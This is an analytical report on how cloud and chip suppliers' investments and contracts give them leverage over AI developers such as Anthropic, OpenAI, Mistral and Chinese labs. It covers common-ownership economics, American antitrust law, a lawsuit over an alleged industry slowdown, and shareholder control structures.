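According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the seven suppliers that invested $26 billion alongside the public offering received 313.3 million shares, about 2.4% of the outstanding stock. They had agreed to invest fixed sums at whatever price the offering set, so the higher price gave them fewer shares. An investor interested only in the return would normally want to know the price first, but a supplier also benefits because the money helps a large customer pay for chips and computing. The $26 billion would cover about four and a half months of the commitments that fall due in the year after September 2026.

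Suppliers can provide credit as well as chips. Rijo reported that the exhibits to Anthropic's prospectus show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42 billion of chip notes. Interest on the full amount would be about $3.8 billion a year. When financing depends on deliveries, a delay can hold up both the chips and the credit, and a developer that loses the credit has to find cash for the next batch.

Supplier financing also spreads the risk of a downturn to the suppliers. If demand for Claude fell sharply, Anthropic might buy fewer chips beyond the minimums in its contracts, and its suppliers would lose sales at the same time as their shares in Anthropic lost value.

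### How a supplier could put pressure on a developer

A supplier can put pressure on an AI company most directly by deciding who gets scarce computing capacity first. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who said that if capacity fell short, Anthropic would have to limit usage, delay new customers or buy computing elsewhere, possibly at a higher price. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies may prioritize their own needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested".

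A supplier that wanted to pressure an AI company by delaying deliveries might not have to break its contract, because deliveries are often late for ordinary reasons. In late October 2026, Microsoft told investors that some of the computing capacity it rents from other companies would arrive later than planned. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell a deliberate delay from a real shortage.

Prices matter most when a developer needs more computing than it has already ordered. Anthropic's minimum spending commitments are sums of money, and the amount of computing they buy is not in the published terms. A supplier could offer a generous discount on the next order in exchange for a longer commitment or another concession. The FTC staff similarly raised the possibility that developers accept longer spending commitments than they otherwise would because these come bundled with investment and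 computing.

An investor can influence a developer by withholding money only if the developer needs it soon. OpenAI did in 2022, when it expanded its sales effort to keep Microsoft's investments coming. Anthropic had no such need at the end of 2026, because its cash and short-term investments from before the listing, plus the proceeds of the offering and the private share sale, would cover more than three years of commitments at the coming year's rate.

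### Alternatives, contracts and the supplier's own stake

Having several suppliers weakens each one's threats, though it protects a developer better in a negotiation about next year's supply than in a dispute about next week's. Google's minimum is less than 14% of Anthropic's total commitments, and would be about a quarter if Anthropic also bought the additional computing planned for 2028 to 2031. But a developer cannot switch suppliers quickly, because software written for one kind of chip often has to be rewritten for another. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later.

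Long contracts bind the supplier as well as the developer, though the supplier's obligations are less visible in the published terms. A shorter commitment can leave a developer more exposed. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that SpaceX sells Anthropic computing for $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that lasts until May 2029 but that either side can cancel. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* puts the notice period at 90 days. The payments come to $15 billion a year, nearly as much as Google's average minimum. SpaceX has an AI business of its own and did not take part in the private share sale.

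Suppliers with large stakes also have a lot to lose if the developer fails. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its notes and shares in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026. If Amazon damaged Anthropic enough to reduce that value by 10%, Amazon would lose about $24 billion on paper, more than Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon over two years.

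A stake is a much weaker restraint on hard bargaining. Even with all its notes converted, Amazon would collect all of a price rise as a supplier and bear only 23.6% of the cost as a shareholder.

Suppliers can also depend on the AI company. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's yearly commitments equal 1.5% of revenue at Amazon, about 4% at Alphabet and 39% at Akamai, which runs a global network of servers. At Nscale, a data centre company, the commitment is about 23 times revenue. Losing Anthropic as a customer would barely reduce Amazon's sales, but Nscale's future may depend on keeping the contract. A small supplier like Nscale cannot credibly threaten Anthropic, even if Anthropic badly needs its computing capacity.

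### Which rights suppliers have used

The FTC staff found that cloud companies had exercised their consultation and control rights to varying degrees, but the staff did not publish an example of a company using one of these rights to change a developer's decision. There is better evidence of cloud companies using some of their other rights.

| Right or source of pressure | Who had it | Evidence of use |
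|---|---|---|
| Consultation or advance notice | At least one cloud company | Use varied; no published example of a changed decision |
| Parity with the developer's own API | At least one cloud company | No published case of a delayed launch |
| Business and financial information | At least one cloud company | It regularly received the information |
| Outputs of the developer's models | At least one cloud company | It planned to train its own models on them |
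| Control over computing supply | Microsoft, over OpenAI | British regulator found that Microsoft's conduct affected OpenAI's sales |
| Minimum spending | Google, Amazon and Microsoft, over Anthropic | Binding now; no published payment for unused computing |

Information rights are the easiest to use, because a cloud company only has to read what it receives. Their use is therefore the best documented, but what the companies did with the information is harder to establish. FTC staff found that at least one cloud company used data about models on its platform to make business decisions. They did not determine whether cloud companies were copying the kinds of models that sold well.

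The public record shows no case of Amazon, Google or Microsoft threatening to withhold computing or sales to change a decision at Anthropic. The warnings in the prospectus are not evidence of one, since a company going public has to tell investors what might go wrong as well as what already has. But a supplier may not need to make a threat. A developer that expects a supplier to object to a plan can drop it first, and that would leave no trace in a contract or a filing.

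## Investors with stakes in rival developers, and American antitrust law

Amazon owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI and sells AI models that compete with theirs. Such an investor can gain when rivals compete less, even if it has no votes and makes no threats. American merger law can apply to such a stake without proof that the investor has any control, the requirement that stopped the British and European reviews. But no American court has yet decided whether a stake in a rival AI developer breaks that law.

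### Who holds shares in both companies

At least 95 investors have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PitchBook figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*. That is about two fifths of OpenAI's roughly 230 investors and a third of Anthropic's 300. The shared investors include the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund, though some of the group bought their shares indirectly from employees or earlier investors.

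Venture capital firms used to back only one company in a new field, because they considered a stake in a direct competitor a conflict of interest. Sound Ventures, which had already invested in OpenAI, got permission from both chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, before it invested in Anthropic. Reuters reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had asked investors in a new funding round not to back certain rivals, including Anthropic. The present overlap in investors suggests the request had little lasting effect.

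Most of the largest corporate holders are suppliers. The table combines the stakes reported in Anthropic's final prospectus with pre-listing estimates from Siegler's *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*.

| Investor | Share of Anthropic | Share of OpenAI | Business in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | 1.8%, or about 6% if it invests all it has promised | Cloud computing, chips, its own Nova models |
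| Google | 13.4% | None | Cloud computing, chips, its own Gemini models |
| Microsoft | 1.3% before the listing | About 23% | Cloud computing, its own models and assistants |
| Nvidia | 2.6% before the listing | About 4% | Mainly chips |
| SoftBank | None | About 13% once it has paid every instalment | Mainly investment |

Microsoft and Nvidia bought more Anthropic shares at the listing. The Philadelphia Inquirer also counts Google among the companies with stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, but only in a general sentence without figures. Siegler's account is more convincing because it goes through the holdings one by one, and it puts Google's share of OpenAI at zero.

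Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are therefore common owners of the two rivals. Google owns part of only one, but it competes directly with that developer, as Amazon and Microsoft also do.

### A stake in your own competitor

Suppose Google raises the price of Gemini and loses customers who brought in $100 million a year in profit. If half of them move to Claude and Anthropic earns the same margin on them, Anthropic gains $50 million a year. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so its share of that gain is $6.7 million, which offsets 6.7% of its loss. The stake therefore makes it slightly less costly for Google to raise prices or spend less on improving Gemini.

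The effect does not depend on Google having votes or influence, because the stake changes Google's incentives, not Anthropic's. Making the stake non-voting would therefore not reduce the effect. The effect is small, however. If Google owned all of Anthropic, it would recover $50 million, more than seven times as much. On the same assumptions, Amazon would recover 11.8% if it converted all its notes into shares.

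Supply contracts can add to these figures. If Anthropic had to buy another $20 million of computing from Google to serve its new customers, and Google made a 30% margin, Google would gain a further $6 million. A cloud company's supply contract can therefore weaken competition about as much as its shares do.

### One investor in two competitors

Common ownership works differently, because the investor has to affect how at least one of the companies behaves. The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed a way to measure this in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000). They began with the standard index of market concentration, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. For two firms with 50% each, the index is 50² + 50² = 5,000.

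O'Brien and Salop assume that managers try to please their shareholders, and give more weight to those with more control. If some of those shareholders also own part of a competitor, the managers will care a little about the competitor's profits. For two firms, A and B, the weight that A's managers put on B's profits is

(sum over all holders of control of A × economic rights in B) ÷ (sum over all holders of control of A × economic rights in A).

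The modified index is the standard index plus the product of this weight and the two market shares, plus the same product for the weight that B's managers put on A's profits.

Suppose each firm has its own founder, who owns 85% of it, and one investor owns the other 15% of both. If control is proportional to shares, the investor adds 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 to the numerator. A's founder adds nothing because he or she owns none of B. The denominator is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, so the weight is about 0.03, and A's managers value a dollar of B's profit at three cents. The addition is 2 × 50 × 50 × 0.0302, or about 151 points. For comparison, under their 2023 merger guidelines, the American agencies presume harm when a merger in a highly concentrated market raises the standard index by more than 100 points.

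If the investor's shares carry no control, the numerator is zero and the index does not rise. The same is arguably true even if the shares vote, because a founder with 85% of the votes can ignore everyone else. The 151-point increase depends entirely on the assumption that managers give a 15% holder's interests 15% of the weight in their decisions.

If only formal rights count, the index adds nothing for OpenAI and Anthropic, because Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have no general votes at Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors. The investors' contracts may still give them some control, but the formula has no way to convert a cloud contract into a percentage.

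### The dispute over air fares

José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tested the theory on American airlines, several of which had the same large asset managers as shareholders. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), they compared changes in the index with changes in fares on individual routes between 2001 and 2014. They estimated that fares were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. They also studied the 2009 merger of two asset managers, BlackRock and Barclays Global Investors, which changed how much the airlines' shareholders overlapped for reasons that had little to do with air fares. Fares still rose more on routes where the overlap grew more.

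Critics objected that the index includes market shares as well as ownership, and that demand and costs affect both market shares and fares. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reexamined the evidence in 2022 and concluded that the link with fares came from market shares, not from ownership or control. In an earlier paper, O'Brien and three other economists found no evidence that common ownership had raised fares.

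That seriously weakens the best-known evidence that common ownership raises prices. Even if the original estimate is right, it concerns funds that could vote their shares in every airline and sold the airlines nothing, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a few suppliers holding non-voting shares in companies that spend billions of dollars with them.

### Could shared investors slow a race?

Softer competition usually hurts customers, but it might be welcome if developers are releasing models before testing them properly. Suppose an early release would add $1 billion to a developer's value, $700 million of it at a rival's expense, but would also expose the developer to $500 million in expected losses from accidents and lawsuits. An investor with 10% of the developer and none of the rival would gain $50 million, while an investor with 10% of both would lose $20 million. The second investor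 would therefore prefer that the developer delay the release.

Few large investors have such even stakes in rival developers. With 14.6% of Anthropic and 1.8% of OpenAI, Amazon would gain about $60 million overall if Anthropic released early, but lose about $93 million if OpenAI did. It would therefore have a reason to want Anthropic to move quickly and OpenAI to be cautious. Suppliers also sell more chips and computing when all the developers are racing. None of these calculations includes harm to the public that the developer never has to pay for.

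Evidence from other industries is mixed. Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor found in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (2023) that venture capitalists with stakes in competing pharmaceutical start-ups held back projects and funding at the ones that had fallen behind. This avoids duplicated effort but does not make the leader more careful. In separate research, Schmalz and three other economists found that common ownership was associated with less innovation where companies' products were close substitutes, and with more where the companies could use each other's technology. OpenAI and Anthropic plausibly fit both descriptions.

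No public example has emerged of a shared investor asking either company to delay a model, and most of the 95 shared investors could not have forced a delay.

### What American law forbids

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main American merger statute, bans buying "any part" of another company's stock if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially, even if the buyer does not gain control. In 1957 the Supreme Court applied it to the chemical company du Pont, which had bought 23% of General Motors in 1917–19 and supplied the carmaker with paints and fabrics. The government did not sue until 1949, but the court held that it could challenge the stake whenever the threat to competition appeared. Under such a rule, the British regulator's late start on Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI would not have mattered.

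Section 7 exempts shares that a buyer acquires "solely for investment" and does not use to reduce competition. Du Pont could not rely on this exemption because the court found that it had used its shares to win General Motors' business. Amazon and Google might also struggle to rely on it, since each invested in Anthropic and won very large cloud contracts from it. However, Anthropic buys from several competing suppliers, whereas du Pont's rivals had trouble selling to General Motors.

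An investor that gives up its votes can still face an antitrust suit. Dairy Farmers of America, a cooperative, held interests in two dairies that competed to supply milk to schools, and it made one of its stakes non-voting after the government sued. A federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that the case could go ahead, because a partial owner may still have reasons to discourage competition. The government must still prove that a stake is likely to reduce competition substantially, which would be difficult if the only harm were a 6.7% recovery of lost margins.

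The agencies may not learn of these stakes in advance. Companies must notify them before large purchases of voting shares, but an investor that acquires no more than 10% of a company's voting shares, purely as an investment, is exempt. The agencies generally do not accept that a competitor qualifies for this exemption as a passive investor. But non-voting shares do not count towards the notification requirement, and convertible notes count only when they convert into voting shares. Amazon could therefore own 14.6% of Anthropic, or even 23.6%, without having been required to notify the agencies. Even when no notification is required, the agencies can still sue under section 7.

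Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions for small companies and those whose competing sales are minor. The antitrust agencies also apply it when one investor sends different people to the two boards. For example, partners of Sequoia sit on the boards of both DoorDash and Instacart, which an antitrust scholar considers probably illegal (Garfinkle 2026, *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z*). Section 8 does not prohibit owning shares in two rivals, and its text does not mention board observers, so it has little effect on cloud companies that own stakes but appoint no directors.

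### The proposal that Google sell its Anthropic shares

American authorities came closest to breaking up one of these relationships in a case about internet search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. That November, the Justice Department and a group of states asked the court, as a remedy, to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies whose products might compete with search. One of those companies was Anthropic, in which Google then held roughly 14%.

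Anthropic objected in February 2025, arguing that forcing Google to sell its stake would lower Anthropic's value, make it harder for the company to raise money, and help larger rivals such as OpenAI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in keeping its investor, but the argument has some merit. A quick forced sale by a large shareholder may lower the price at which a young company can issue new shares, which would make it a weaker competitor to Google.

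In March 2025, the Justice Department withdrew its demand that Google sell its stake in Anthropic, citing a risk of unintended consequences in a quickly changing field. It asked instead that Google notify the government before making further AI investments. That September, Judge Mehta barred exclusive distribution contracts for search and the Gemini app and ordered Google to share some data with competitors, but let it keep Chrome and its Anthropic stake.

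Mehta therefore never ruled on whether the stake harmed competition. He showed restraint partly because AI chatbots were increasingly competing with search. Google owned part of one chatbot maker, Anthropic, and later invested far more in it.

### Khan's criticism and the case for the investments

Lina Khan opened the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into the cloud partnerships to find out whether they gave dominant firms "undue influence" (O'Brien 2024, *Lina Khan takes on AI with FTC inquiry into Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership*). When Anthropic listed in November 2026, Khan, by then out of office, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about (Lichtenberg).

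Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, argues that a few firms can hold shares and supply contracts across most leading developers without any one deal giving them control. The market then looks concentrated, but the authorities have no single transaction to block. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, published by Tech Policy Press, calls for action on different grounds, treating the investments as part of a financial loop that feeds an AI bubble.

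The two Republican commissioners who dissented from part of the commission's report had agreed with some of this analysis. In a statement that Andrew Ferguson joined, Melissa Holyoak wrote that the report left "no doubt" about the power of Google, Amazon and Microsoft to shape AI products, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025).

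The best defence of the investments is that they funded competition. Amazon and Google had put about $41 billion into Anthropic before the listing, nearly a third of the more than $130 billion it had raised. With less money, Anthropic might have been a weaker competitor to Gemini and ChatGPT. Anthropic made the same argument in the search case. Siegler sees the stakes as fairly straightforward hedging, since a cloud company profits whether its own models win or its partner's do.

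Khan is right that the conflicts exist, since Anthropic itself warns investors about them. There is much less evidence that they have raised prices or held back a product. The possible remedies also have drawbacks. Vaithyanathan mentions proposals to stop cloud companies from making foundation models and chip designers from investing in AI developers. He acknowledges that a legal test broad enough to catch scattered influence would also catch ordinary investments. A ban on chip designers' stakes would have ruled out Nvidia's investments in Anthropic, though not its chip sales.

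### Lawsuits over restraint and a slowdown

In a private suit, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), ChatGPT subscribers allege that Microsoft used a secretive early agreement to restrain OpenAI, which they describe as its direct competitor. They claim that this inflated ChatGPT's prices, which reached 100 to 200 times those of competitors per token (a fragment of text) during a price war in February 2025. The alleged harm comes from a contract. Microsoft's economic interest in OpenAI helps explain why the two companies made that contract, but a supplier with no shares in OpenAI could impose the same restraint.

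A newer case concerns an alleged agreement among the developers themselves. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). Their only claim is under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They seek an injunction and triple damages for themselves and other subscribers.

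The claim centres on an essay Amodei published on 12 September calling for industry-wide coordination to limit the pace of AI progress. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed agreement the same day. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

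*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, but Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs present Amodei's request as evidence that the companies understood the risk, and Altman's reply as evidence of intent. In April, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, told a conference that his staff discussed unlawful collaboration among AI companies "every single day", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

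Four executives have publicly favoured slower AI development, but they have not necessarily agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs' allegation that company representatives had met regularly since July may help their case more. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But the companies could have worked together on safety standards without promising to delay models.

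Damages are another difficulty, because the plaintiffs paid the same subscription price as before. They therefore claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that they pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would under competition. They concede that a deal made in September could not yet have affected the products on sale.

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, good intentions may not make it lawful. The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. It held that believing competition itself is harmful is not a defence. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or a federal agency for safety rules or an exemption. The defendants' responses were due in mid-October, and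 the first case conference is on 23 December.

As Levine and Stan describe it, the case rests on what executives said and on contacts between their companies, not on shared investors. Section 1 applies to an agreement between competitors regardless of who owns them. Google's stake in Anthropic is unlikely to help the defence. A parent company cannot illegally conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns, because the law treats them as one business, but Google and Anthropic remain separate businesses because Google holds only 13.4%, without votes.

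## Mistral and Chinese developers: minority stakes outside the United States

Developers in France and China also take money from large technology companies. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese corporate records, found that Tencent has invested in all five of China's leading independent developers and Alibaba in three, although both build their own frontier models. These investors have little formal power at MiniMax, where the founder has a clear majority of the general votes. At Zhipu, eight shareholders who vote together hold less than 30% of the votes. Public records do not show who controls Moonshot.

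### Mistral's largest investor has an advisory seat

The Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for printing computer chips, became the largest investor in the French developer Mistral in September 2025. ASML (2025) announced that it was investing €1.3 billion and that the two companies would explore using Mistral's models in ASML's products, research and operations. ASML got about 11% of Mistral, at a valuation of close to €12 billion, according to Capital Brief's *ASML becomes biggest Mistral shareholder with EU1.3b investment*. Any later share issue would reduce that percentage unless ASML bought more shares.

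ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, also joined Mistral's strategic committee. Startups Magazine describes the role as advisory, so ASML would need some other right to stop a sale or a model release. ASML also has less commercial leverage over Mistral than Amazon has over Anthropic, because it is Mistral's customer and does not supply its computing power. Microsoft's stake is much smaller, at less than 1%, and the British regulator found that Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral.

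If ASML was the biggest single shareholder, none of Mistral's three founders owned more than 11% after the round, and together they owned at most a third. They could control a larger percentage of the votes if their shares carry extra votes or other shareholders have agreed to support them.

The founders set Mistral up as a simplified joint-stock company, a French form whose articles of association largely determine who decides what. Under French law, the shareholders decide collectively on a merger, by whatever majority the articles require, while management would normally decide on a change of release policy. An 11% holder could not sell the company alone, and could block a sale only if the articles or a separate agreement gave it that right.

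The French government has an interest in preventing a foreign takeover of Mistral. The state investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in Mistral and took part in its 2025 funding round. French law also lets the economy ministry block some foreign purchases of companies in sensitive technologies, which can include AI. If an American company tried to buy Mistral, that power would probably matter much more than Bpifrance's shares. This power would not help the government stop Mistral from releasing a model.

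### Zhipu and Hong Kong's 30% line

Zhipu, whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. Under an agreement of 5 April 2023, eight of its shareholders must act in concert, voting together for as long as they hold shares. They include chairman Liu Debing, chief executive Zhang Peng, co-founder Tang Jie and three partnerships.

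An agreement like this combines several modest stakes into one large block. It can also name a person whose decision the others follow, as in an agreement that another listing applicant disclosed through HKEX, which runs Hong Kong's stock exchange.

Hong Kong's listing rules define a controlling shareholder as a person or group with at least 30% of the votes at general meetings, or with the power to decide most of the board's members. A shareholder can therefore count as controlling and still be outvoted. Zhipu's group has met this definition at some times and not at others.

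| Date | Group's share of votes | Description in Zhipu's documents |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Almost 37% | No controlling shareholder |
| Shortly before the listing | 33.03% | Controlling shareholders |
| At the listing, January 2026 | 30.2% | Controlling shareholders |
| Early July 2026 | 29.84% | Single largest group of shareholders |
| After the July share sale, if fully sold | 28.6% | Single largest group of shareholders |

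The first description comes from a filing with mainland regulators, which Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Takes First Step Toward IPO With Pre-Listing Tutoring* reported. Mainland practice distinguishes a controlling shareholder from an "effective controller", and DIGITIMES reported that Tang and Liu were the effective controllers. By the time of the draft prospectus, which HKEX published, the group owned a smaller percentage but counted as a controlling shareholder under Hong Kong's definition. Delaware's statute requires a minority controller to have at least one third of the votes, and the group would have fallen just short of that.

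The group then lost the label without selling any shares. In February the company issued about 5.6 million extra shares under an option that was part of the offering, which diluted the group's stake to below 30%. The group held about 133 million shares both before the listing and in July, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026).

Falling below 30% made little difference to the group's power. With 28.6% of the votes, it can pass an ordinary resolution alone whenever turnout is below about 57%. Chinese company law requires two thirds of the votes cast for a merger or a change to the articles, so the group can block either unless turnout exceeds about 86%. Getting back to 30% would be expensive, because Hong Kong's takeover code generally requires anyone who buys their way to that level to make an offer for everyone else's shares.

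Zhipu's other shareholders would struggle to organise a rival block. The largest outside holders at the listing were the venture firm Legend Capital with 6.16%, the delivery company Meituan with 3.91% and the payments company Ant with 3.65%, according to etnet's *Company Information*. The early investors' special rights, including the right to demand their money back, all ended when Zhipu listed. These investors can now influence the company only through their votes, unless they also have supply contracts with it, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic.

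The group's hold on the board is less secure. Only three of the nine directors signed the voting agreement, so they need two more votes for a majority. The directors can also dilute the group. In June shareholders authorised them to issue new shares equal to 20% of the existing total, and they used part of that authority for the July sale without another vote. Wu and Singh reported in *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing* that a planned second listing would add between 9.1 million and 38.8 million shares. Together with the July sale, that would leave the group with between 26% and 28%. The group would probably still decide most contested votes, but could lose one if the larger outside holders and enough small ones opposed it.

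### MiniMax counts votes in two ways

MiniMax, a Shanghai developer that listed the day after Zhipu, has a controlling shareholder: its founder, Yan Junjie, who is also chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. WireScreen reports that Yan's investment vehicles had 72.1% of the general votes at the listing. After MiniMax issued new shares in July 2026, the vehicles owned 22.7% of the company, but they would still have had about 68% of the general votes if Yan sold nothing.

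Nearly all of Yan's shares belong to a class with extra votes. Hong Kong's rules limit these shares to one vote each on "reserved matters", which include changes to the company's constitution, the choice of independent directors and a voluntary winding-up. Yicai Global's *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value as Chinese AI Startup Debuts* reports that Yan has about 26% of the votes on reserved matters, against 15% for Alibaba, 7.1% for the games company miHoYo, 3.1% for the investment firm IDG and 2.8% for Tencent. The four investors together would have slightly more votes than Yan.

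Yicai's figure for Alibaba may be too high. Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startup MiniMax Pops in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) puts Alibaba's stake at 12.52% of the shares, close to the 12.6% that WireScreen found in August. Yicai also describes the four investors as controlling shareholders, but MiniMax's prospectus gives that status only to Yan and the companies and trust that hold his shares.

Three of MiniMax's nine directors are independent, so the general vote, which Yan controls, fills the other six seats. At Anthropic, the founders' majority fills only three of seven. Under Hong Kong's rules, however, Yan loses his extra votes if he leaves the board or transfers the shares, whereas Anthropic's founders can keep their special share's full voting power even after several of them have left.

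Yan can block any sale that needs a general vote. He also leads the managers who would decide whether to release a model, and Alibaba could not replace him over a decision it disliked.

### Moonshot has two lists of shareholders

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, is still private. Its investors have held their stakes through two companies, a parent registered in the Cayman Islands and an operating company in Beijing. Chinese records cover only the Beijing company. WireScreen found that the founder, Yang Zhilin, owns 51.8% of it.

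That percentage does not establish that Yang controls the group. Companies with an offshore parent often use contracts to give the parent control of the Chinese business and its profits, whoever owns the Chinese company's shares. If Moonshot has such contracts, control of the group depends on votes in the Cayman company, and a majority of the Beijing company's shares would give Yang no votes there.

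Alibaba's stake in Moonshot AI is also uncertain. The Asia Business Daily's *Alibaba Becomes Major Shareholder in 'China's OpenAI' Moonshot* cites Alibaba's 2024 annual report, which disclosed an investment of about $800 million for around 36%. Pandaily's *Alibaba Reveals Investment Details in Moonshot AI* adds that these were preferred shares, which often come with protective provisions. Other reports put the stake as low as the mid-teens, and WireScreen notes that the company has never confirmed a figure.

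Sacra's *Moonshot AI* lists four Moonshot funding rounds since then, the last of which raised $3.5 billion in July 2026 at a reported valuation of $35 billion. If Alibaba had started with 36% and bought nothing in these rounds, dilution would have reduced its stake to about 23%. But The Star's *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026) reports that Alibaba and Tencent both took part in one of them, which IDG led. These figures do not establish how many votes Alibaba has or what it can veto.

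Moonshot's two shareholder lists may soon become one. The company told investors in May 2026 that it would begin dismantling its offshore structure to prepare for a Hong Kong listing, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Sacra cites a Wall Street Journal report from November that Moonshot was moving investors' stakes to its Chinese operating company. Yang's 51.8% stake will fall as those investors join the Beijing register, unless he also receives new shares. A listing prospectus would have to identify anyone with 30% or more of the votes. For now, outsiders cannot tell who could approve a sale of Moonshot or replace its chief executive.

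### State investors and state regulators

WireScreen traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to 18 government bodies, including 7.4% to the national social security fund. All 18 invest indirectly, by owning parts of the funds and partnerships that own the shares, so the 18.1% measures economic interest and not votes.

Suppose a city owns half of a fund that holds 10% of a developer. WireScreen's method would attribute a 5% stake to the city, but the fund's manager would normally vote the whole 10%. The city therefore influences all of those votes or none, depending on whether it can direct the manager. The government bodies behind Moonshot range from a national ministry-level agency to district offices, and they may have different goals.

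Government bodies own 4.9% of Zhipu, and Tsinghua University owns another 3.5%. Much of this money is local: Shen, in *Chinese AI unicorn Zhipu adds Beijing, Shenzhen government funds as shareholders*, reported investments by funds from those two cities, and Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Secures 140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) names others from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Cities compete for technology companies, so their funds would not necessarily vote together. Even if they and the university did, they would have less than a third as many votes as the founders' group.

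Under the reported terms of DeepSeek's June 2026 funding round, the state received voting rights through a national AI fund with a 0.28% stake, while Tencent and the other commercial investors received none. The founder owns 81.6% of the company, so the fund cannot change the result of any vote.

The Chinese state has stronger means of influence than these shares. Moonshot is rebuilding its whole corporate structure because Chinese regulators have tightened their requirements for listing abroad, and its competitor StepFun dismantled its offshore structure in April 2026. The attorneys general of Delaware and California similarly changed OpenAI's structure without owning any of the company. MiniMax still has a foreign parent, but its Chinese operating business depends on licences from Chinese authorities. Zhipu sells to public bodies and warns investors about "evolving and extensive regulation"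 of AI in China.

Foreign governments can apply pressure too. In January 2025 the United States put Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. Zhipu's directors said this had caused no material harm, because the company did not rely on the restricted items.

In its prospectus, Zhipu connects its ownership to customers more clearly than to safety or release decisions. It says some businesses avoid AI from technology giants that compete with them and prefer an independent supplier, which gives Zhipu a commercial reason to keep any one giant's stake small. Zhipu also presents publishing its model weights, the trained numbers that let others run a model themselves, as a way to attract developers. It published the weights of a large model in 2022, before the city funds invested in 2024 and 2025, and those of its flagship GLM-4.5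 in July 2025. The practice therefore predates the funds' investments and continued after they began.

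## Safety and release decisions: what investors, boards and regulators did

Zhipu's publication dates are weak evidence of what its investors wanted. Decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic are better documented, because reporters, courts and the companies have described who pushed for which outcome. Microsoft reportedly tested a model on its own initiative. Anthropic's backers lobbied its managers over a military contract, and Anthropic's new public shareholders learned of a training delay from an essay on the chief executive's website.

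### Microsoft's reported test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. According to Microsoft, the two companies defined levels of capability, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or use in a product. The review included finding out what the model could do. The companies used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

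Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on users in India through its Bing search engine in 2022, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and the companies' joint board had not cleared it.

The joint board had formal authority to decide. But Microsoft had a licence and its own computers, so it could put the model into Bing without asking OpenAI to release anything, and OpenAI's directors had no power over Microsoft's products.

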